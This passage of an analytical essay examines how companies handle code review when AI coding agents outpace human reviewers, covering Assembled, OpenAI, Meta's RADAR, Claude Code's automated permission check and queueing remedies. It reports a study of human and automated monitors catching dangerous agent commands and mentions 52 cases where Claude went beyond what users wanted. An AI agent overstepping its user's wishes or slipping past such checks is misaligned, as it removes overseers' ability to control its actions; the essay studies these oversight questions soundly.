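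Agents had been submitting more changes, and the average change had become 2.5 times as large, but the number of reviewers had stayed the same. The extra changes alone would have lengthened the queue, and their larger size lengthened it further. Hiring more reviewers might have shortened the wait, but Wang doesn't discuss it.

Assembled built an automated reviewer instead. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model review each change separately, and another agent, running on the same OpenAI model, applies the company's approval policy to their findings. The policy excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more and changes to sensitive areas such as billing and permissions. A change also needs a good description and direct evidence that it works. A person reviews any change that doesn't qualify.

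In the three weeks after the whole team got access, automatic approvals grew to 43% of merges. Total merges reached 2.4 times their level before the company adopted agents. If both figures describe the same weeks, people approved about 1.4 times as many changes as before (0.57 × 2.4). The changes people approved were also the larger or riskier ones. Assembled therefore seems to have kept its reviewers busy with different work, though Wang reports no reviewer hours.

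Assembled's choice of which changes can skip human review suggests that labor cost motivated it more than latency did. Billing changes still wait for a person, whereas a company worried mainly about delays to urgent work would have looked for a faster way to ship billing fixes. The largest increase was in work that could wait. Refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, rose 7.5-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for bug fixes and 2.5-fold for new features. According to Wang, engineers used to consider whether a small improvement was worth a reviewer's attention, and often left it alone.

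He also gives an explanation based on speed. The median automated review takes eight minutes, so an engineer knows roughly when the answer will come and can start a small job without losing track of it. Assembled's results can't separate these explanations, because the automated reviewer both cut the wait from many hours to minutes and eliminated the human reviewer's time. A company could separate them by delaying some automatic approvals for 16 hours. If engineers still submitted as many small improvements, the demand on reviewers' attention would have been the obstacle.

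Large changes also moved faster through human review. Merges of changes over 600 lines rose 3.5-fold, and the slowest tenth of them waited no longer than before, even though the automated reviewer generally didn't approve them. Wang argues that "review capacity is about concentration as much as hours", and that reviewers concentrated better once small changes stopped interrupting them. Reviewers may also have read large changes less carefully, which his figures don't measure.

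The automated review costs an estimated $3.57 per attempt. If a human review costs $50, as at the invented company, automated review saves money when it approves more than about 7% of changes, not counting the damage from wrong approvals. The labor savings alone could justify the system, even if shorter waits had no value.

Assembled's account is a company's description of its own product rather than a trial. Bug reports fell 27% and the share of reversed changes held steady at 0.8%, but Wang cautions that the period is too short to be conclusive because people often report bugs late. Engineers also began shaping their changes to fit the policy. Many wrote better descriptions and split large changes into smaller ones, but a looser policy would have attracted changes because the software didn't check them closely.

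### Waiting and attention in an OpenAI experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a more radical experiment at OpenAI, in which a team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, the team's Codex agents produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests, directed by three engineers at first and seven by the end. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all of the reviewing.

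Lopopolo gives two easily confused reasons for limiting human review. The first is delay. He writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to, so the team lets few checks block a merge. The second is labor. He calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource" and says that people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck.

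The claim about waiting supports merging first and reviewing later, but not leaving code unread, because a person could read it the next day without holding anything up. The claim about attention supports leaving code unread even when there is no hurry. Part of the waiting didn't involve people. Lopopolo also applies the claim about waiting to automated tests that fail at random, which the team often reruns later instead of letting them block a merge.

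The team's early habits show that labor cost mattered more than latency. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code that agents had already merged. Because the code was already in the product, this work delayed nothing. The team still replaced it with agents that look for bad patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can check in under a minute. Lopopolo explained that the Friday sessions "didn't scale", which is a complaint about hours of labor.

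Reviewing everything beforehand would have taken about as much time. Each engineer accounted for an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, and reviewing them for half an hour each would have taken 1.75 hours, or 22% of an eight-hour day. That estimate is probably too low, because a million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages almost 700 lines each, which would have counted as a large change at Assembled.

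Lopopolo says merging with so few checks would be irresponsible when agents produce little, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment in tools and tests. The product had hundreds of internal users, so a bad merge could do less harm than at a bank. OpenAI also sells Codex, and an account of agents that need almost no supervision helps sell it. In a talk also called *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo names human time, human and model attention, and the amount of text a model can consider at once as the limiting factors.

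### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's decision to replace most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check affects the review of single actions, not finished changes. Its accounts of the decision mention three problems, each of which relates differently to latency cost and labor cost.

Delay is the simplest cost. If the agent stops for permission one minute after its user leaves for an hour-long lunch, it sits idle for 59 minutes. Anthropic described this problem when it launched the automated check, saying that people couldn't start a large task and walk away.

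A user can avoid that delay by staying at the desk, but then the prompts interrupt their other work. Answering 100 prompts at five seconds each takes only about eight minutes, but the prompts may arrive throughout an entire afternoon. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, "hated babysitting approval prompts". One of them had already built a tool that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person through a chat service. Interruption is a labor cost because it breaks the user's concentration, but a log of active review time would include almost none of it.

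The third problem is fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts first. People who see too many prompts stop reading them. Users accepted 93% of prompts, and many used a setting that switched the prompts off. Anthropic later put the acceptance rate at 97% and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. High acceptance alone doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did object when a question seemed worth their time.

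Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

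If one command in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate) and people catch 13.6% of those, they read about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command they catch. At five seconds a prompt and $100 an hour, each catch costs about $1,000 in labor, though each prompt costs only about 14 cents. Fatigue is also a labor problem, because people have less attention than reviewing the prompts requires.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so real users may be more careful. The comparison also used obviously dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it says the check is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

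Companies appear to have removed the approval prompts mainly because of delay and interruption. Adobe's merchandising platform team and Nuro's research teams let agents work through long tasks without approvals, but people still receive the finished pull requests for review. A company worried mainly about delay would do the same, removing the checks that stop the agent midway and keeping the one at the end. Gwern's argument that people are too slow to stay in the loop fits these prompts better than it fits the review of finished code.

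Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that adopted the automated check, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. This may overstate the benefit, since people who already use agents heavily have the most to gain from switching.

### Changes that merge without a human reviewer

Public projects offer far more data on missing review, but less insight into motives. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests that merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The median pull request took 25 minutes to merge for Claude Code and 4.3 hours for Cursor.

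Skipping review to save time could explain those figures, but some of these developers may have had no colleague to ask, or may have read the code themselves without leaving a record. The sample is also small, averaging fewer than 40 changes per agent.

Whether a change gets human review may depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. Its counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. On reviewed agent-written changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. But most changes in these projects had no recorded human review even when people wrote them, so the lack of review wasn't specific to agent-written code.

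Company data on the trend are more limited. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that in Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), merges with no review rose 31.3% as AI adoption increased, and median time in review rose more than fivefold. Because both figures rose, reviewers were probably short of time. If companies had dropped review to avoid delay, review queues should have shortened, unless they dropped too little to keep up with the growth in changes.

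### Developers who slow the agents down

Organizations that are short of reviewers can limit incoming work instead of dropping review. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one part of a process becomes much faster, people need to throttle input. His example is Pi, an open-source coding agent whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they don't yet trust and sometimes stop taking contributions for a while. He contrasts it with OpenClaw, another AI project, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests.

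Cutting the hypothetical team's agents from six to three does not reduce the number of changes reviewed, because its reviewers finish as many with three agents as with six. It also stops the backlog from growing. The company loses only the changes that it would have merged unread.

Meeting an output target can depend on those unread changes. Suppose reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied had done the same number of reviews, but managers had limited the agents to keep the old shares of reviewed work. Keeping the share with any human review at 89% would have limited growth in pull requests to about 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold, and output per developer would have risen about 1.6-fold. Keeping the share with a substantive review at 39% would have limited the gain per developer to about 10%. The company couldn't have doubled output per developer and kept commenting on the same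 share of changes without far more reviewing.

Ronacher favors throttling for the sake of accountability. A machine can't take responsibility for the code it ships, so the people who do need to understand that code, and their understanding limits the pace. He doesn't claim that throttling will prevail. He can imagine a future in which machines write and review changes overnight and people approve them in the morning without much thought, but he finds it unappealing.

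Many open-source projects have chosen something between throttling and dropping review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of policies on AI contributions in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. It found that 118 projects had a policy, and 74% of the policies required human involvement. Most allowed AI assistance, so the maintainers were mainly asking contributors to do some of the checking.

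Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents said they would spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a reason that fit the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They were more likely to postpone or reject changes that lacked these, but they didn't reject changes merely because an AI had written them. These answers may differ from what the respondents do when they are busy.

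The labor cost of review is clearly the motive here. Volunteer maintainers rarely face a release date that makes a stranger's contribution urgent, and the contributor bears most of the delay. Yet the shortage of reviewers' time leads maintainers to turn contributions away instead of merging them unread. They act differently from a company with an output target, perhaps because they gain little from another merged change and have to deal with its faults.

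Projects can also resume review after skipping it. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its sample of public projects received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%. Developers who had first merged agents' work without review began to treat it much like other people's work, even though reviewing took more of their time.

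That trend conflicts with Amplifying's figure of 44.3% from a few months later. The samples cover different projects and may differ on whether the developer who assigned the task counts as a reviewer. The paper warns that this choice alone can reverse the comparison between agents' and people's work. It also cites research in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so changes can get little attention even when people review them again.

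### Stated reasons and actual choices

People in the software industry often attribute the decline of human review to a need for speed. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx, blames pressure from the market, managers and investors to ship faster. Saoud Khalifah, who runs a company that verifies AI output, says a person would need weeks to read thousands of changed lines, which would cancel the productivity gain. Those weeks would add labor cost as well as delay. Both men work for companies that sell code-checking software.

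Longer accounts by practitioners tend to start with the reviewers' workload. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* builds a model from blog posts and Reddit threads, which usually begins with agents producing more code than people can read. The extra load makes people read less carefully or lose the will to review, and delay appears mainly as a result. An AI system labeled the documents, and people who write publicly about agents are often enthusiasts or sellers, so the model describes what practitioners believe rather than what caused any company's decision.

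The companies' choices about reviewing finished work fit the labor explanation better than the latency one. None of the three switched to having people read every change after release, which would have removed the delay but kept the full labor cost. The company that He and colleagues studied let changes bypass reviewers without making substantive review faster, Assembled freed its reviewers from checking small improvements that could have waited, and OpenAI's team even stopped cleaning up code that was already live. Delay and interruption are a stronger explanation for removing approval prompts in the middle of a task, since companies still reviewed the result.

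People may talk more about delay because they can see it. In Assembled's data, the wait had grown from 3.5 to 16 hours, but Wang could not report a comparable figure for the time his reviewers spent reading. A manager who tries to shorten the wait will often end up cutting the reading without deciding that its labor cost was too high.

The labor explanation would be weaker if a company had dropped review because its reviewers answered too slowly, even though they had time to spare. OpenAI's team comes closest to this case, because its engineers could have fitted half-hour reviews into their days. But they chose to spend that time improving the agents' tools and instructions, so even there review would have taken time from other work.

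## Remedies that cut delay and remedies that cut hours

At its normal load, the invented team keeps up with its 21.6 changes a day, so a company can get changes through sooner by shortening the wait for review. With six agents, the team falls 24 changes further behind every day. The backlog would grow just as fast if reviewers responded sooner, because they would still have only 12 hours a day for reading.

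### Reminders and named reviewers

Some changes wait because a reviewer has forgotten them. Meta's Nudgebot finds changes that have waited unusually long, picks the reviewers most likely to act, and sends them a chat message with buttons to start the review. In Meta's experiment, average time in review fell 7%, excluding weekends, and the share of changes waiting more than three days fell 12%. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* reports that reviewers also gave their first response 9.9% sooner, with no significant worsening in the measures Meta watches for side effects. The reminders therefore seem to have cut delay without making reviewers read less.

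In *Build your own “intelligent” code review reminder*, Greiler claims a much larger effect for a similar tool at Microsoft, 60% faster completion. Meta's 7% is an average over all changes, including the many that needed no reminder, which may explain part of the gap.

Reminders do little to shorten waits when reviewers are already busy. A reviewer who opens an overdue change leaves another one waiting, so the average wait falls only if reviewers make more time for reviews or work faster. Even a 7% cut would take only 13 minutes off the hypothetical team's three-hour wait.

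Asking one person to review a change, instead of a whole team, can also reduce delay, because each member of a team can leave the change to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a randomized test at Meta in which naming one person cut time in review by 11.6%, while reviewers spent as long on each change as before. The observational Mozilla study found almost no difference between group and individual requests, but the randomized test is better evidence.

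In another test at Meta, software that steered requests away from overloaded reviewers cut the top-ranked reviewer's load by about 18% but left time in review unchanged. This kind of balancing protects the most popular reviewers from exhaustion, but it may send some changes to people who know the code less well.

### Time zones and priority

A repair that an agent finishes at 17:00 waits 16 hours for a reviewer who starts at 9:00. A colleague eight time zones to the west could review it at once. Spreading reviewers across time zones covers more of the day with the same number of reviewer hours.

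The average wait improves less than this example suggests. The invented team receives 21.6 changes every 24 hours and has about eight in its queue at any moment, nights included, so by Little's law a change waits about nine clock hours on weekdays. If the company spreads the same four people over two or three shifts, and agents submit work evenly through all of them, fewer reviewers are on duty at a time and the queue moves more slowly. The queue still holds about eight changes, so the average wait is still about nine hours.

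Reviewers in other time zones therefore help mainly with urgent repairs and with agents that submit work while everyone would otherwise be asleep. If a reviewer has a question for a requester who has gone to bed, the work still waits overnight.

Priority for blocking work needs no extra staff at all. Suppose one change in ten holds up other work, as each step of the database task does, and reviewers always take those changes next. The standard formula for a queue with priorities gives:

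wait for a blocking change = time left on the current review ÷ (1 − share of review time that blocking changes use)

A blocking change that goes to the front of the queue waits about 20 minutes instead of three hours, because the current review has 18 minutes left on average and blocking changes use 9% of the available review time. The database task then takes about nine hours instead of 22.5. Ordinary changes wait three hours and 18 minutes, and the average wait over all changes is still three hours.

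Priority also keeps working when the team is overloaded. With six agents, blocking changes would wait about 25 minutes, while the backlog of ordinary changes would grow by 24 a day. It fails if people start marking everything as blocking.

### Releasing first and reviewing afterward

Meta wrote in 2022 that people had to review every change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has moved part of the company toward Apache's custom of Commit-Then-Review.

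When a Meta engineer submits a change, RADAR checks whether the author and the affected files qualify, has an AI model read the code, and compares the change's risk score with a limit. By default, only the safest 5% of changes pass. The author can release a passing change immediately, and a person reads it afterward unless it meets stricter conditions that remove the need for that review. Qualifying changes from automated tools go in after a set delay, during which a person can reject them. If nobody looks at a change in that time, it gets no human review, as with lazy consensus.

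Releasing a change before review avoids a certain delay but risks exposing users to a fault. If one change in ten has a fault and reviewers catch 80% of these, blocking review delays every change to keep faults from users in 8% of them. Releasing first is then worthwhile when an hour with a live fault does less than 12.5 times (1 ÷ 0.08) as much harm as an hour of delay. Most internal reports would meet this condition, but a change that could stop customers from paying probably wouldn't.

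The comparison assumes that the company can undo the change. It can restore an earlier version of a web page within minutes, but it can't recall an email to 10,000 customers or recover a deleted table that has no backup. Review after such an action can only establish what went wrong. In the database task, only the final deletion would have to wait for a person to check the earlier steps.

The reviewers still have as much to read, and since nobody is waiting for their verdicts, they have less reason to get to it.

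### Sampling and exemptions

Saving hours means leaving some work unread. If reviewers read one change in ten, chosen at random, they save 90% of the labor and find about a tenth of the faults that full review would have found. The sample is more useful for estimating how many faults get through. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 60 sampled changes, the fault rate is probably below 5% (by a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size). Reviewers who catch only 80% of faults would need 75 clean changes for the same conclusion.

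Assembled used such checks to adjust its automated reviewer. During the trial, according to Wang, the team that owned the approval policy read every change, compared its own decisions with the software's, and found that the policy was rejecting far too many changes. After the wider launch, the team checked approval quality daily, and later less often.

A company can also use risk to choose which changes people review. Meta scores changes with a model that predicts whether they will cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as a random 10% would. The other 40% of incident-causing changes are among those scored as less risky.

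RADAR uses the score together with fixed rules. It never exempts open-source code or code covered by US rules on financial reporting. Some of its changes come from "runbooks", which are saved instructions for an AI agent to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reversed them.

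By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The rules had already picked out the safest changes, so these ratios don't show that the software reviews better than people. A fairer test would compare people and software on changes with the same risk score. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. They give no figure for reviewer hours.

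Exemptions could let the invented team barely keep up with six agents. If 60% of the 48 daily changes are low-risk and reviewers read a tenth of those plus all the others, they do about 22 reviews a day, which takes 11 hours at 30 minutes each. But the changes they still review are likely to be harder than average, and at 33 minutes each the work would slightly exceed the 12 hours available.

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, recommends a similar division. He would merge routine library updates automatically, spot-check code that developers have only reorganized, and closely read changes that are hard to reverse. His company sells merge automation and would gain from this approach.

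Teams can spend part of the saved time on the riskiest work. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. For half of them, software assigned an additional expert reviewer and asked engineers for a reason if they tried to merge without approval. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured risk scores, not incidents, so engineers may have improved their changes or only made them look safer to the scoring model.

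### What automated reviewers cost

AI reviewers are much cheaper than human reviewers, but the most expensive costs about 20 times as much as the cheapest. The last column converts each price into the working time of a human reviewer who costs $100 an hour.

| Reviewer | Cost per review | Usual time | Power to approve | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's managed service | $15 to $25 on average | 20 minutes | none | 9 to 15 minutes |
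| Assembled's own system | $3.57 | 8 minutes | low-risk changes | about 2 minutes |
| Cloudflare's own system | $0.98 (median) | 3 minutes 39 seconds | approves or blocks | 35 seconds |

Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that several agents examine a change for different kinds of fault, another step checks their findings, and the service posts the remaining ones as comments. The service doesn't approve or block changes, so at $20 a review it adds to the cost of human review unless it saves the reviewer at least 12 minutes. Running it after each of three updates would cost $60, more than the half-hour human review. Once a company reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips further reviews, and developers can merge without them.

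Some customers may be buying the service to get more checking rather than to save labor hours. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), says customers reported that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests, and it promises a review built for depth instead of speed.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet-infrastructure company keeps the price of AI code review down. A change of up to ten lines gets two AI agents, and a large or security-sensitive one gets seven or more. Only serious problems block a merge, and an engineer can override the software with a comment. The price and time in the table come from a daily.dev summary covering 131,246 reviews in 30 days.

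### Whether automated review helps

The largest study of AI reviewers links them to faster decisions but not to better reviews. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. All of them had moved from human reviewers to AI models that comment on a change, and then to agents that can also search the code and run tools.

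Zhong and colleagues measured the days from opening a change to deciding on it, per thousand changed lines. The figure fell from 8.5 before AI to 6.0 with agents in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that adopted review agents quickly. It stayed nearly the same in projects that had used the earlier AI models on nearly every change.

Decisions probably got faster. Larger pull requests alone could lower this measure, since a two-day decision counts as four days per thousand lines on a 500-line pull request and two on a 1,000-line one. But the share of pull requests above 500 lines stayed flat, and fewer took more than two days. The study can't establish that AI reviewers were the cause, because much else changed in these projects between 2022 and 2026.

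To assess quality, Zhong and colleagues counted warning signs such as a missing description or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. After AI reviewers were introduced, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from authors repeatedly having the same reviewer, which happens automatically when one AI system reviews everything. The study didn't count the faults that reviewers missed, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers caught more or fewer.

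In the fastest reviews, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then usually answered with one short comment, such as "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." Reviewers probably spent less time on these changes, but they also checked less. Comments from the earlier AI models, however, seem to have added to reviewers' work. When people started a review and an AI model joined in, the median number of human comments was four, compared with two when only people took part.

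In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 78% of reviewers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. METR's trial is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own sense of speed. The survey also doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. But interviews suggested that heavy volume leads people to adopt AI review, so the most overloaded reviewers may also be its heaviest users, which could hide a real benefit.

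### More review time, smaller changes and better evidence

Hiring a fifth reviewer shortens the invented team's wait to 41 minutes but costs $300 a day. A company may be able to get more review time from the people it already has. When Meta's review tool began offering reviewers another suitable change as soon as they finished one, review actions rose by 17%. If the invented team's capacity rose by as much, its wait would fall from three hours to about 57 minutes. The extra two hours of availability would come out of the reviewers' other work.

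The evidence on smaller changes conflicts. *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity* found no evidence that small changes merge faster, while a speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution says that pull requests over 600 lines take 3.5 times as long as those of 50 lines or fewer. Even if the speaker is right, splitting a 600-line change into twelve 50-line parts would take about 3.4 times as long (12 ÷ 3.5) as the single change if each part has to wait for the previous one. At Assembled, splitting large features regularly produced stacks of 20 pull requests for a single project.

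Splitting a change can also add labor. If a reviewer needs five minutes to recover the context each time, reviewing twelve parts takes 55 minutes longer than reviewing one large change. The main advantage of splitting is fewer very long reviews. Because waits grow with the variation in review times, a company that splits its rare five-hour reviews could shorten the wait for everyone without saving any reviewer time.

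Agents can save reviewers some work by attaching test results, screenshots or a recording of the repaired page. Producing these takes only agent time, which costs little. Near full utilization, saving three minutes per review cuts the hypothetical team's wait from three hours to 77 minutes. Wang reports that this kind of evidence became more common on all of Assembled's pull requests, including those that people review. However, reviewers may check the screenshot, which shows a page the agent chose, instead of the program itself.

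### A cap on each reviewer's load

A company can also decide how much its reviewers will read and slow the agents to match. Suppose the invented company allows three waiting changes per reviewer. Once 12 are waiting, agents can't submit more until somebody finishes a review. At 24 reviews a day, the wait for review stays near four hours, even with six agents.

The cap moves the delay to an earlier stage. The 24 tasks a day that agents can't submit wait on a to-do list, and customers get those results no sooner. But a task on the list doesn't conflict with other code, repeat a fault from another change or use computing power, and the company can still cancel it or move it up. Reviewers still have half an hour for each change.

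Without the cap, the team could halve its reading time per change and check all 48 changes. In the earlier example, that lets 2.4 faults a day through, compared with about 0.5 when the team reads 24 changes properly. Removing the cap therefore adds 24 changes and about 1.9 faults a day, so the cap is worthwhile if preventing one missed fault is worth more than about 12 additional changes. The cap should limit reading time, because if it limits the number of changes, people will submit fewer but larger ones.

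Meta limits its automated tools in a related way, capping each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its record. The caps keep any one runbook from flooding the merge system, so they don't directly protect reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene as one way that groups of interacting agents can fail. A cap is meant to prevent that overload, though nobody seems to have published a trial of one with coding agents.

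The backlog in the table below is what remains unread after five days. Six agents open 48 changes a day and the team has 12 reviewer hours a day, except where the remedy changes those figures.

| Remedy | Delay | Reviewer hours | Unread after five days | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and named reviewers | falls somewhat | unchanged | 120 | requests that people overlook |
| Several time zones | falls for urgent and overnight work | unchanged | 120 | urgent repairs, agents that run at night |
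| Priority for blocking work | falls for blocking changes, rises for others | unchanged | 120, nearly all ordinary changes | steps that depend on one another |
| After-the-fact review | disappears | unchanged | 120, already live | changes that are easy to undo |
| Exempting 60% of changes and sampling a tenth of those | falls | fall | none, if the other reviews stay at 30 minutes | low-risk changes of a familiar kind |
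| AI comments that save 12 minutes a review | falls | fall | 40 | code that software can test |
| A fifth reviewer | falls | same per change | 90 | work that needs expert judgment |
| Smaller changes | falls if the parts are independent | unchanged or higher | about 120 changes' worth | large jobs that divide cleanly |
| Evidence that saves three minutes a review | falls | fall slightly | 107 | results that a test or recording can demonstrate |
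| Load cap | moves to before the agent starts | limited to what people can do well | 12 | work in which a missed fault is expensive |
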